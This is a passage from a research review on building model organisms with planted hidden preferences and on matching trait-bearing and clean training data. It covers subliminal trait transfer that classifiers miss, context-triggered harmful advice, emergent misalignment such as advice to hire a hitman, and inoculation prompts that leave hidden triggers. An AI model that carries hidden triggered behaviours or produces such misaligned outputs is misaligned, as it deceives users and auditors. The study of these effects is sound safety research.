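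That conclusion would be wrong if the Italian responses are short because they leave out the timings, since the regression would then attribute a real fault to length. Dubois and colleagues worried about a similar case, in which a developer deliberately cuts off a model's worst answers so that the correction attributes the losses to length. They limited how much the length term could explain, which reduces the problem but can't separate length from quality when short answers are always the bad ones. Li and colleagues likewise warn that length and real quality may be correlated.

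A response can be longer without being better. When Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4's answers three times over, the longer versions won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. A researcher who matches length therefore has to check quality separately.

### When equal length is wrong

Some traits make answers longer, and matching length can then create a quality gap between trait-bearing and clean responses. Suppose the assistant is meant to give a 150-token recipe and then add 40 tokens explaining why Italian food is the best choice. If the researcher limits the whole response to 150 tokens, the recipe has to shrink to 110 and may lose its timings. If the researcher extends the clean responses to 190 tokens, the extra 40 may be filler.

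Padding measurably lowers the quality of answers. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers full of broad, unrelated details that, by their measure, contained about as much information as its ordinary answers. The padded answers lost most of their comparisons. They also acknowledge that stretching or shortening an answer to fit a length interval can change its meaning or quality.

It is better to match the part of the response that the trait doesn't change. In this example, both recipes should be about 150 tokens long, and the 40 tokens that the trait adds can stay. This follows the statistical rule against matching on anything the treatment changes.

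The model could then learn that food answers should be long, instead of learning to praise Italian food. The researcher can add a useful 40-token passage to some of the clean responses, perhaps on storing leftovers or replacing an ingredient. Length then no longer identifies the trait, and the recipes keep details such as timings. If there is nothing useful to add, it is probably better to accept the length difference and report it. Park and colleagues' length term is another option for DPO.

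### A default system prompt in every example

Two identical responses can still reach the model with different text around them. A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant". A chat template is the fixed pattern that joins the system prompt, the user's message and the response into a single text, with markers between them. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the researcher doesn't supply one.

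In a 2026 experiment described on a forum, a default system prompt spoiled a control model. The experimenter wanted to study a model that gives harmful advice only in certain contexts. As a clean control, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. They left the system prompt blank, so the template added "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." to every example.

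The control gave harmful answers unexpectedly often. Its rate was 4.99% with the sentence naming Qwen and 2.08% without it, compared with zero in both cases before training. The experimenter had also left the system prompt blank during the first tests, so the supposed clean baseline was actually the triggered condition. Two repeats of the training gave gaps of 4.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

The effect is small and somewhat uncertain. The sentence also made the trained model less coherent, and the gap in the first run falls from 2.9 points to 1.7 when the total includes incoherent answers. Three of the 26 test questions account for almost half of the gap. It's also unclear why the training caused any harm. One possibility is that the conversations included some harmful replies left over from an older data set.

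Giving both training sets the same system prompt would not have prevented this, because every example already had the same one. It does prevent a different failure, which can occur when the trait-bearing file has no system prompts and the clean file has its own. The template then adds its default system prompt only to the trait-bearing examples, and that prompt may become a trigger for the Italian food preference. The original files look normal, so the researcher has to compare the final training texts to catch this.

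When the system prompt is constant, the researcher can instead use several, and sometimes none, in the same proportions in the trait-bearing and clean sets. They should then measure how often the model expresses the preference under each of these conditions, and under at least one system prompt that never appeared in training.

### Subliminal learning

The model that wrote the examples can also pass on a preference that isn't visible in them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then trained a second copy of the same starting model, the student, on the rest.

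According to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after training than before. Cloud and colleagues compared it with a student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction, so number training by itself doesn't explain the result. They found similar effects with other animals and trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. Neither they nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the traits in the data.

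The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same origin. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights.

#### The 2026 follow-ups

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for how a preference can transfer through numbers. Telling a model that it loves owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. This slightly changes everything the model writes, including numbers, and a student trained to imitate those numbers ends up with a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the preference almost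 entirely failed to transfer. Some preferences never transferred at all. In Qwen, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't make the model prefer those animals, and neither did training on the teacher's numbers. A preference for Italian food therefore might not transfer, but adding its vector to the model is a way to find out that takes little compute.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, considered the effect fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and its rank limits how many independent changes the add-on can make. They found that preferences transferred best at middling ranks and not at all when they trained every weight. The system prompt also mattered. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt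 that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. At rank 8, it named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% under an empty one and 0.9% under Qwen's default. As in the forum experiment, training had tied the behaviour to an incidental sentence in the training examples.

The result for rank didn't hold up when Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with every weight trained. These figures come from whichever learning rate gave the strongest preference, so they show how strong transfer can be more than how strong it usually is. Transfer also increased with the number of different examples,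 and the preference needed far more data to transfer when every weight was trained than at rank 2. LoRA is therefore the riskier choice if stray preferences are a concern, even though it changes the model less.

Starting the teacher and student from different models doesn't fully prevent transfer either. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the teacher's preference. The remaining answers can still influence models from other families. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that later researchers traced this influence to faint hints in the wording, which readers can often find.

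Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, detected such hints even when no single answer looked suspicious. They turned each answer into a vector, subtracted the vector of a neutral model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the whole data set. They then looked up the words closest to the average. For a GPT-4.1 teacher that liked the United Kingdom, these included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". When the neutral answers came from the same model as the biased ones, their best version found a word related to the preference in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. The method worked much less well when they didn't know which model had written the data.

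### Who should write the clean examples

Matching the source seems to require using one model and one system prompt for both sets, but if that prompt gives the model a love of Italian food, the clean examples will also come from a model with the trait. Removing every mention of Italian food won't necessarily make them clean, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* showed with paraphrases, though the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

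Clean examples are supposed to teach the model organism to behave normally outside the trigger context. If they carry the preference, the model may bring up Italian food in bedtime stories and holiday advice. A control model trained on them may also acquire the preference. Suppose the model organism recommends Italian food 80% of the time and a proper control recommends it 15% of the time. If the contaminated control recommends it 35% of the time, the measured effect of training falls from 65 percentage points to 45.

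The researcher should therefore use the same model for both sets but leave the trait out of the instructions for the clean one. The two prompts can still be nearly identical, for instance by asking for "a suitable Italian dish" in one and "a suitable dish" in the other. For the trait-bearing set, an instruction about the edit may be safer than one about the writer's character, such as "You love Italian food", because the subliminal experiments used instructions about character.

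The same caution applies to choosing examples. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass to a student through the scores of a judge that has it. Feng, Springer and colleagues also trained models on pairs from an existing preference data set, selecting those in which a biased system prompt made the chosen response relatively more likely. The models picked up the bias although no biased model had written any of the responses. A model with the trait should therefore not score, select or rewrite the clean examples.

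If a model from another family writes both sets, this should remove most signals that depend on the writer and the trained model sharing an origin. But the trained model may pick up the writer's style, which is a concern for existing hidden-preference models that learned from another model's outputs. Having the starting model write both sets with a neutral prompt avoids most of the change in style. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student trained on numbers from an unbiased copy named the cat in 2.9% of answers, compared with 3.1% before training. A student trained on numbers from a cat-loving copy named the cat in 91.1% of answers.

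The method of Jürß and Liò can quickly check data that someone else has already written, but it needs neutral answers to the same prompts. A researcher who can generate those answers might as well train on them instead. A more direct test is to train a model on the clean examples alone and see whether it recommends Italian food more often than before. The test should include the system prompt from training, since the preference may not appear without it. It should also include ordinary requests, such as one for a short story. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but still brought up the teacher's animal elsewhere.

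## Controlled experiments on flawed and confounded training data

Matching response quality takes work and data, so whether it is worth doing depends on how much harm unmatched examples do. The loss functions imply that a model trained on flawed examples will learn the flaw along with the preference on prompts like those in training, but they don't determine how far the flaw spreads. Some experiments test this spread by training on answers that are bad throughout, and others by training on a useful behaviour that always comes with an unwanted feature.

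### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response was code with an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model rated it harmful, such as advising an unhappy wife to hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers reached about 50% in GPT-4.1 and were nearly absent in weaker models.

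Two controls narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so coding data alone was not responsible. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code with prompts in which the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as what it writes.

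The second control matters for matching because the same response can be flawed after one prompt and fine after another. "Just cook some pasta, toss in the chickpeas" is a careless answer to someone who wants a recipe but a reasonable one to someone who wants a quick idea. A researcher who compares the two sets of responses without their prompts would miss this difference in quality.

The format of the test questions also mattered. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers inside a Python template, misaligned answers became more common in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Similarly, a model organism trained on careless recipes might do well on a general chat test but badly on prompts that resemble its training data, so the tests should include both.

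Work by Turner and colleagues, cited in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), makes it unlikely that these models are simply broken and that their alarming answers are just nonsense. They trained smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent.

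However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code, and it was concentrated in the largest models. The paper also reports that stopping training early let models learn the task without becoming misaligned. Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would work, because their models kept improving at the narrow task after misalignment began to appear. Stopping early when training a hidden preference might limit the spread of a flaw but leave the model expressing the preference too rarely.

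### Harmful, wrong or merely poor

Unlike an insecure program, which can hurt someone, a recipe without timings is only unhelpful. The experiments so far therefore provide little evidence about ordinary quality gaps unless harmless flaws generalize in the same way.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. The wrong answers caused misalignment in every field and the correct ones did not. Because the same model wrote all the answers, the difference probably comes from their content. But in most of the fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, wrong advice is also harmful.

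Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, removed most of the harm from the training data. They had a model give wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. A judge model rated the wrongness of each version from 1 to 10. The researchers sorted the answers into five training sets and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each. For models trained on maths answers, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the least wrong set to over 60% with the most wrong. Models trained on correct answers stayed at the starting rate. Misalignment also rose with wrongness in the other three fields.

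Within each field, the trained models' answers to new questions were about as wrong as the answers they were trained on, as we would expect if SFT is mostly imitation.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to a conflict between what the model states and what it represents as true. After training, the models gave wrong answers in their own words but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests. If this explanation is correct, training on careless recipes should do less damage than training on false ones, because a recipe that leaves out the timings states nothing the model takes to be untrue. It would teach the model to leave out timings without making it malicious. A risotto recipe rewritten to simmer for only ten minutes is more worrying, since the model probably knows the rice will be hard.

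The most wrong answers had probably been through the most rewrites, so the effects of wrongness and rewriting can't be fully separated. Wang and colleagues found a slightly different pattern, with subtly wrong answers causing a little more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This may be due to how they scored answers, because their scoring treats absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers.

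A second experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tests the explanation more directly. For each of 12 facts, they generated two training sets asserting the same falsehood. For the first set, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false; for the second, they described a world in which it was true. They then removed these instructions, leaving two sets that answered the same types of question at similar length. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false set and a judge model looking for harm flagged at most 1.2%, so neither check would have revealed the problem. Two sets can therefore look equally good to a judge and still affect a model differently.

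#### Naturally poor answers

An appendix by Wang and colleagues contains the nearest test of answers that are merely poor. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 5,000 low-quality maths answers written by people, and separately on about 3,500 high-quality ones. They also compared secure and insecure code by human programmers. The models soon became incoherent, sometimes after only five or ten training steps, and some of the incoherent models gave misaligned answers. Among models below a limit on incoherence, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every data set. Models trained on flawed human data were only slightly worse than those trained on good human data, and not consistently.

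So training on poor answers doesn't necessarily make a model malicious. Wang and colleagues suspect that the incoherence came from training on text unlike the model's own. When GPT-4o made minimal changes to four of the data sets, many of them barely noticeable, models trained on the edited data were less incoherent and less misaligned. This suggests that training a model organism on text unlike its own can damage it even when the answers are good.

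These tests measured only malice, so they could not show whether the model had become careless on other topics. Flaws in training data can affect a model's other behavior without making it malicious. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on code written to cheat its tests, and the model scored 0% on their misalignment questions. But it was more likely than a control to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have. A researcher worried about careless recipes should therefore test for carelessness on other topics.

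#### When the preference itself is odd

Training a model on a preference can cause misalignment even when the writing in the examples has no flaws. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The training answers were harmless, but the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a control model trained on popular tastes did not.

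This result suggests that a model organism may misbehave because its planted preference is strange, even if the trait-bearing and clean examples are equally well written. A preference for Italian food is common, so it is probably closer to the control. A preference for raw onions at breakfast would carry more risk. Training a second model on an ordinary preference, with responses of the same quality, would help separate the effect of a strange preference from that of mismatched response quality.

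### How much bad data it takes, and how to repair it

Filters always miss some bad answers, so the effect of a small share of them matters. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. If the trait-bearing half of a model organism's training data were flawed, its share of bad answers would be 50%, which is between those figures.

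The model had changed internally well before its behaviour became misaligned. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's activity into features that people can interpret. One feature, which they call "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. An auditor who examines the model's internal activity might therefore notice bad data that has no visible effect on behaviour.

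Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting bad training answers with replacing them, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Epifano chose a quarter of the bad answers and either removed them or replaced each with a corrected answer to the same prompt. Replacing them reduced misalignment by about a third, while deleting them made little measurable difference. Paraphrasing the answers while keeping the bad advice didn't clearly help.

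That is a reason to regenerate rejected responses instead of dropping them, provided regeneration fixes the flaw. The evidence is limited because three-quarters of the bad answers remained in the data either way, and a corrected answer may help mainly by contradicting the ones that remained. If a researcher could find every bad answer, deleting them all might work just as well.

Adding good data elsewhere is less dependable. Wang and colleagues found that further training on about 120 secure programs removed almost all the misalignment caused by training on insecure ones. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on harmless data, either mixed in from the start or added afterwards, could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues from the original training.

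A separate-prompts arrangement has the same structure, since it mixes flawed food answers with good answers to everything else. The good answers may confine the flaw to food questions without removing it. This helps users who never ask about food, but makes the food answers stand out more to an auditor.

### A feature that comes with the right answer

Shuieh and colleagues built training data meant to teach a model to give correct answers, but an irrelevant pattern accompanied those answers, much as a flaw can accompany a hidden preference. For example, correct answers about a passage might always contain a date while wrong ones didn't. The pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

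Shuieh and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes with SFT, DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad). They trained one model for each combination of nine patterns, two rates, three methods and three sizes, for a total of 162. This table shows accuracy on broader test questions, averaged over the three sizes, with the 10% figure before the 90% figure.

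| Task and pattern in the correct answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: always between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Passages: contain certain common words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Passages: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Passages: come from late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
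| Passages: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

The other two patterns involved special words at the ends of sentences. Most of the models for these patterns scored close to zero at both rates, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

An extra word or date changed accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points in either direction. The large drops came from patterns that affected the content of the answer. A model trained mostly on "no answer" often fails to answer, and one trained on answers from late in the passage may overlook the beginning. In the Italian example, exclamation marks resemble the extra date, and missing timings are closer to "no answer". If the comparison holds, researchers should prioritize matching on substance.

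Stylistic features may still matter, because Shuieh and colleagues measured only accuracy. A model that added a pointless date to every correct answer would lose no accuracy, but an auditor could notice the habit. In their experiment with headings, Geng and colleagues counted the planted feature itself and found that DPO greatly exaggerated it.

DPO's accuracy in the table never fell by more than three points, but this may not mean that DPO is more robust than SFT. SFT went through the data three times, while DPO went through it only once and at a much lower learning rate. The DPO models' accuracy on passages stayed close to 30% whatever the pattern, which suggests that training hadn't changed them much. The experiment had no condition without the pattern, so it can't show whether 10% already did harm.

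### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a researcher can't match the quality of the two sets of responses. The trait-bearing responses may come from a fixed collection, or every rewrite may introduce new flaws. In these cases, the researcher can use inoculation prompting, which leaves the responses unchanged but adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the flaw. The researcher removes the instruction after training. Ideally, the model will have learned to show the flaw only when asked.

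Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When they trained it on the same answers but began every prompt with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. When they paired the same answers with an instruction to capitalise instead, the model wrote in Spanish with almost no capitals.

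Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the flaw less surprising, which leaves training less to correct. The bound on the SFT loss gives a rough estimate of this effect. In the earlier example, where 80% of the Italian responses omit timings and the model omits them 20% of the time, the excess loss is at least 0.83 nats per response. If an instruction such as "don't bother with timings" raises the model's omission rate to 70% before training, the minimum falls to 0.03 nats. If it raises the rate to only 30%, the minimum is still 0.53 nats, so most of the pressure to learn the flaw remains.

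This fits a result in *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), the second group to develop the method. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. A researcher can therefore try several instructions on the model before training and use the one that produces the most careless recipes.

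In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews had the reverse pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. They recovered most of the accuracy lost to this pattern by adding an instruction that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings. Instructions about the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

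#### Costs

A researcher has to know about a flaw to ask for it, just as with matching. A broad instruction may require less specific knowledge. For models trained on insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that calling the assistant malicious and evil worked about as well as describing the subtle errors in its code. By analogy, "give a careless answer" might cover faults nobody has listed. But the method is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattering users, Wichers and colleagues found that "behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "respond as if the above solution is correct". They also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

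Some models can't or won't follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give harmful advice often had no effect on untrained models, perhaps because the models refused. This should be less of a problem for quality gaps, since few models would refuse to leave out details such as cooking times.

A greater concern is that the method can weaken the wanted trait. If the request for carelessness appears in every Italian example and in no clean one, the model might learn to recommend Italian food only when someone asks for a careless answer. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested six pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviours and found that inoculating every example reduced the wanted behaviour. The unwanted behaviour also still appeared under some prompts that hadn't asked for it.

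Their solution uses a small set of examples, 5% of the data, that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. The researchers repeated these examples until they filled 25% of the training run. They paired them with varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted behaviour, and kept the inoculation instruction for the rest of the data. On average, the model kept more of the wanted behaviour and learned less of the unwanted one. Mistaking a flawed example for a good one did much more harm than mistaking a good one for a flawed one, so a researcher should be strict about what goes into the small set.

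Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested what the small set needs to contain. In one experiment, they wanted the model to answer in French but not to write in capitals. When the set contained ordinary answers with neither feature, the model stopped writing in capitals but rarely answered in French. When it contained French answers without capitals, the model answered in French much more often. The researcher therefore needs some careful Italian recipes, not just careful curry recipes, though apparently only a few.

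#### A second hidden behaviour

Inoculation also leaves users able to trigger the unwanted behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested models trained with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues and found that 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed the name of the unwanted trait. A variant that replaces the name with a newly trained token, which users can't type, reduced this to at most 8%, though it weakened the wanted behaviour in one of the three model families.

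For a model organism, this makes it unclear which audit findings should count as correct. An auditor who asks for a rough idea for dinner might get a strangely bad recipe and conclude, correctly, that training has affected how the model responds to such requests. The researcher planted that behaviour too, but only as a side effect of hiding something else. Anyone who uses inoculation should therefore record the instruction and decide in advance whether finding it counts as a success.

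The method is also a poor fit for traits that inherently make answers worse. Wichers and colleagues used it to stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users, so a researcher who used it while trying to plant that behaviour would be training it away. Inoculation may still prevent the consequences of such a trait. Tan and colleagues' instruction about malice prevented most of the broader misalignment, but the models continued to write insecure code without being asked.

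Rewriting the flawed responses, when possible, is usually better than inoculation because it leaves no extra trigger. Inoculation is more useful when only a few good trait-bearing examples exist and the rest can't be fixed. Researchers have mainly used it with SFT so far, so its value for DPO pairs is unclear.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model to hold a hidden preference, keeps that preference fixed, and varies only the gap in response quality between trait-bearing and clean examples. There may be no published experiment that does this, but each study can substitute for part of such an experiment.

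| Study | What it varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Secure or insecure code | The flaw is harmful, and there is no separate preference |
| Wang and colleagues, human answers | Good or poor maths answers | There is no preference, and the tests looked for malice instead of carelessness |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Five levels of wrongness | There is no preference, and the answers are false instead of careless |
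| Shuieh and colleagues | How often a pattern accompanies correct answers | Nobody measured whether the models adopted the pattern |
| Wichers and colleagues, reviews | The training instruction | The models produced ratings, so there was no writing to get worse |
| Dymkiewicz and colleagues | The share of examples with an unwanted trait, and their prompts | The wanted traits are open and have no trigger context, and the unwanted ones are mostly styles or harmful advice |

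Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closest on quality, because they varied it in steps and had correct controls. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used the most similar structure, writing paired responses to the same requests with the wanted trait in both and the unwanted trait in only one. Their comparisons include models trained entirely on each kind of response, which is the same as comparing a large gap with none.

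The missing experiment would combine the two designs. A researcher could write each Italian recipe at five levels of care, keeping the dish and the prompt fixed, and train one model on each level along with the same careful answers to other questions. Five control models would train on curry recipes written at the same five levels. If the careless Italian models write worse answers about other topics but the careless curry models don't, the preference helps spread the flaw. If both groups get worse by the same amount, the problem is the careless writing itself, and improving the responses matters more than matching them. The experiment would take ten models for each training method, before repeats with different random seeds.

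## Style cues learned by released models

Ordinary assistants provide an accidental, untidy version of the missing experiment, because developers train them on data sets from many sources, each with its own subject and style, so a behaviour and a style often occur together. In most of the links that researchers have found in the finished models, the style of the user's prompt affects the model's behaviour. A hidden preference that comes with careless answers would instead link two features of the response. There is less evidence about links of this kind, and the clearest cases involve a stock phrase in maths answers and the word "goblin".

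### Finding a misplaced behaviour and its source

Murray and colleagues built SURF, a tool that searches for prompts that trigger a fault the researcher describes, such as contradicting a user who is right. For each prompt, SURF picks up to five descriptions from a long list of short ones, such as "The query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores the answer for the fault from 0 to 100. Descriptions that led to high scores get more weight in the next round. A round has about 360 prompts, and the scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds.

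The search needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from late 2025, replied to "Is 5+8=13?" that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7 true?" in all 20 attempts and "Is it true that 2+5=7?" in none, so ignorance of arithmetic can't explain the errors. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used another automated search and found over 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour.

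Such searches show that a fault exists, but not how common it is. All 75 of the top prompts for GPT-5.1 drew an unwarranted refusal, but SURF had selected them for that reason. Rewording the prompts reduced the faults only slightly, whereas adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models reduced them greatly. Someone who tests a model organism only under a long system prompt could therefore miss a style cue that affects its behavior without one.

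Murray and colleagues' other tool, TURF, traces a fault to the training data. They used it on Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by training Llama 3.1 on about 940,000 published examples. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings. Given a faulty answer, one judge describes the answer without being told the fault, and another picks the descriptions that best account for the fault. TURF then retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses and counts how often their prompts fall into each group. The suspected cue is the prompt feature described by the group with the highest count.

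TURF doesn't adjust the count for how common each feature is, so a high count is only a reason to investigate further. Stronger evidence comes from changing the prompts or the training data and observing the effect.

### What Tülu 3 picked up

Tülu 3 sometimes answers a formally worded question about language with unrequested code. When Murray and colleagues traced this habit, 831 of the 1,000 descriptions they retrieved belonged to examples with formal, elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of coding exercises.

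Another cue, the typesetting notation LaTeX, lowers Tülu 3's accuracy on maths questions. One maths set, which supplies 6.8% of the training examples, has LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets. In the same set, 65% of responses use sympy, a software library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy when it answers a user, so it may write the code and invent the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths questions without changing their meaning, the use of sympy rose by 50%, and accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong.

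Layout can have a similar effect. Some of Tülu 3's training examples are tasks that involve extracting information from a passage, with labels such as "Context:" in the prompt and a request for a yes-or-no answer. The researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this layout but left out the request for a short answer. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed, so the layout probably didn't make the questions harder. A version of Tülu 3 trained without the extraction examples would have been a better control.

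The case closest to an ordinary quality gap comes from plainly bad training examples, in which some short, practical questions are answered with fiction. One asks how to ignite a child's passion for reading, and the response is a story titled "Alex's Literary Adventure". On the simple questions that Murray and colleagues show, the trained model answers in a literary style about 8% of the time. They don't report how many of the training examples were bad, so it's unclear whether 8% is more or less than plain imitation would produce.

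Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. Ai2 released versions of Tülu 3 from after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some habits grew stronger between these stages and others weakened, in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but they generally didn't disappear. They also appeared at all three model sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, which only weakly supports the idea that larger models keep unrelated features apart.

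#### Sentence structure as a cue

A cue can be a sentence structure rather than particular words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each subject area its own sentence structures. The largest model scored 0.94 on test questions that used the familiar structure for their subject, but 0.40 on questions that used a structure from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the familiar structure lowered the score only to 0.93.

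That experiment built in the link deliberately, and results for released models were mixed. On a task about the sentiment of short messages, an unfamiliar structure lowered OLMo 2 7B's score from 0.85 to 0.48 but left Llama 4 Maverick's unchanged at 0.33.

Matching the responses does not remove this kind of cue, because the cue is in the prompts. If one model wrote all the food questions for the Italian-food assistant, those questions may share a sentence structure that the other questions lack. The preference could then depend on that structure as well as on food, and it would seem weaker when real users ask in their own words. Taking the food prompts from several sources should help.

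### Removing or balancing the examples

The best causal evidence from Tülu 3 concerns a question format. One of its data sets has about 11,000 prompts that train the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the mistake. Tülu 3 also gives this kind of correction when the claim is true, and denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

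Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying the number of these corrections and the number of added examples with normal answers to questions about real inventions in the same format. Using fewer corrections made the models reject fewer true claims, and so did adding more normal answers. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every condition, so both remedies preserved the behaviour that the corrections were meant to teach.

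The added examples worked by breaking the link between the format and the rejection, as careful answers about Italian food would for a model that has linked Italian food with carelessness. Balancing is useful when trait-bearing examples are scarce, because the researcher doesn't have to discard any.

Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts lowered the rate of false rejections further, although most of those prompts weren't about inventions. Examples elsewhere in the mixture can evidently strengthen a habit. A researcher who inspects only the trait-bearing examples could miss clean examples that strengthen the same habit, such as curt answers to questions about gardening. These training runs stopped after SFT, so they don't show whether balancing still helps after reinforcement learning.

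### A stock phrase in maths answers

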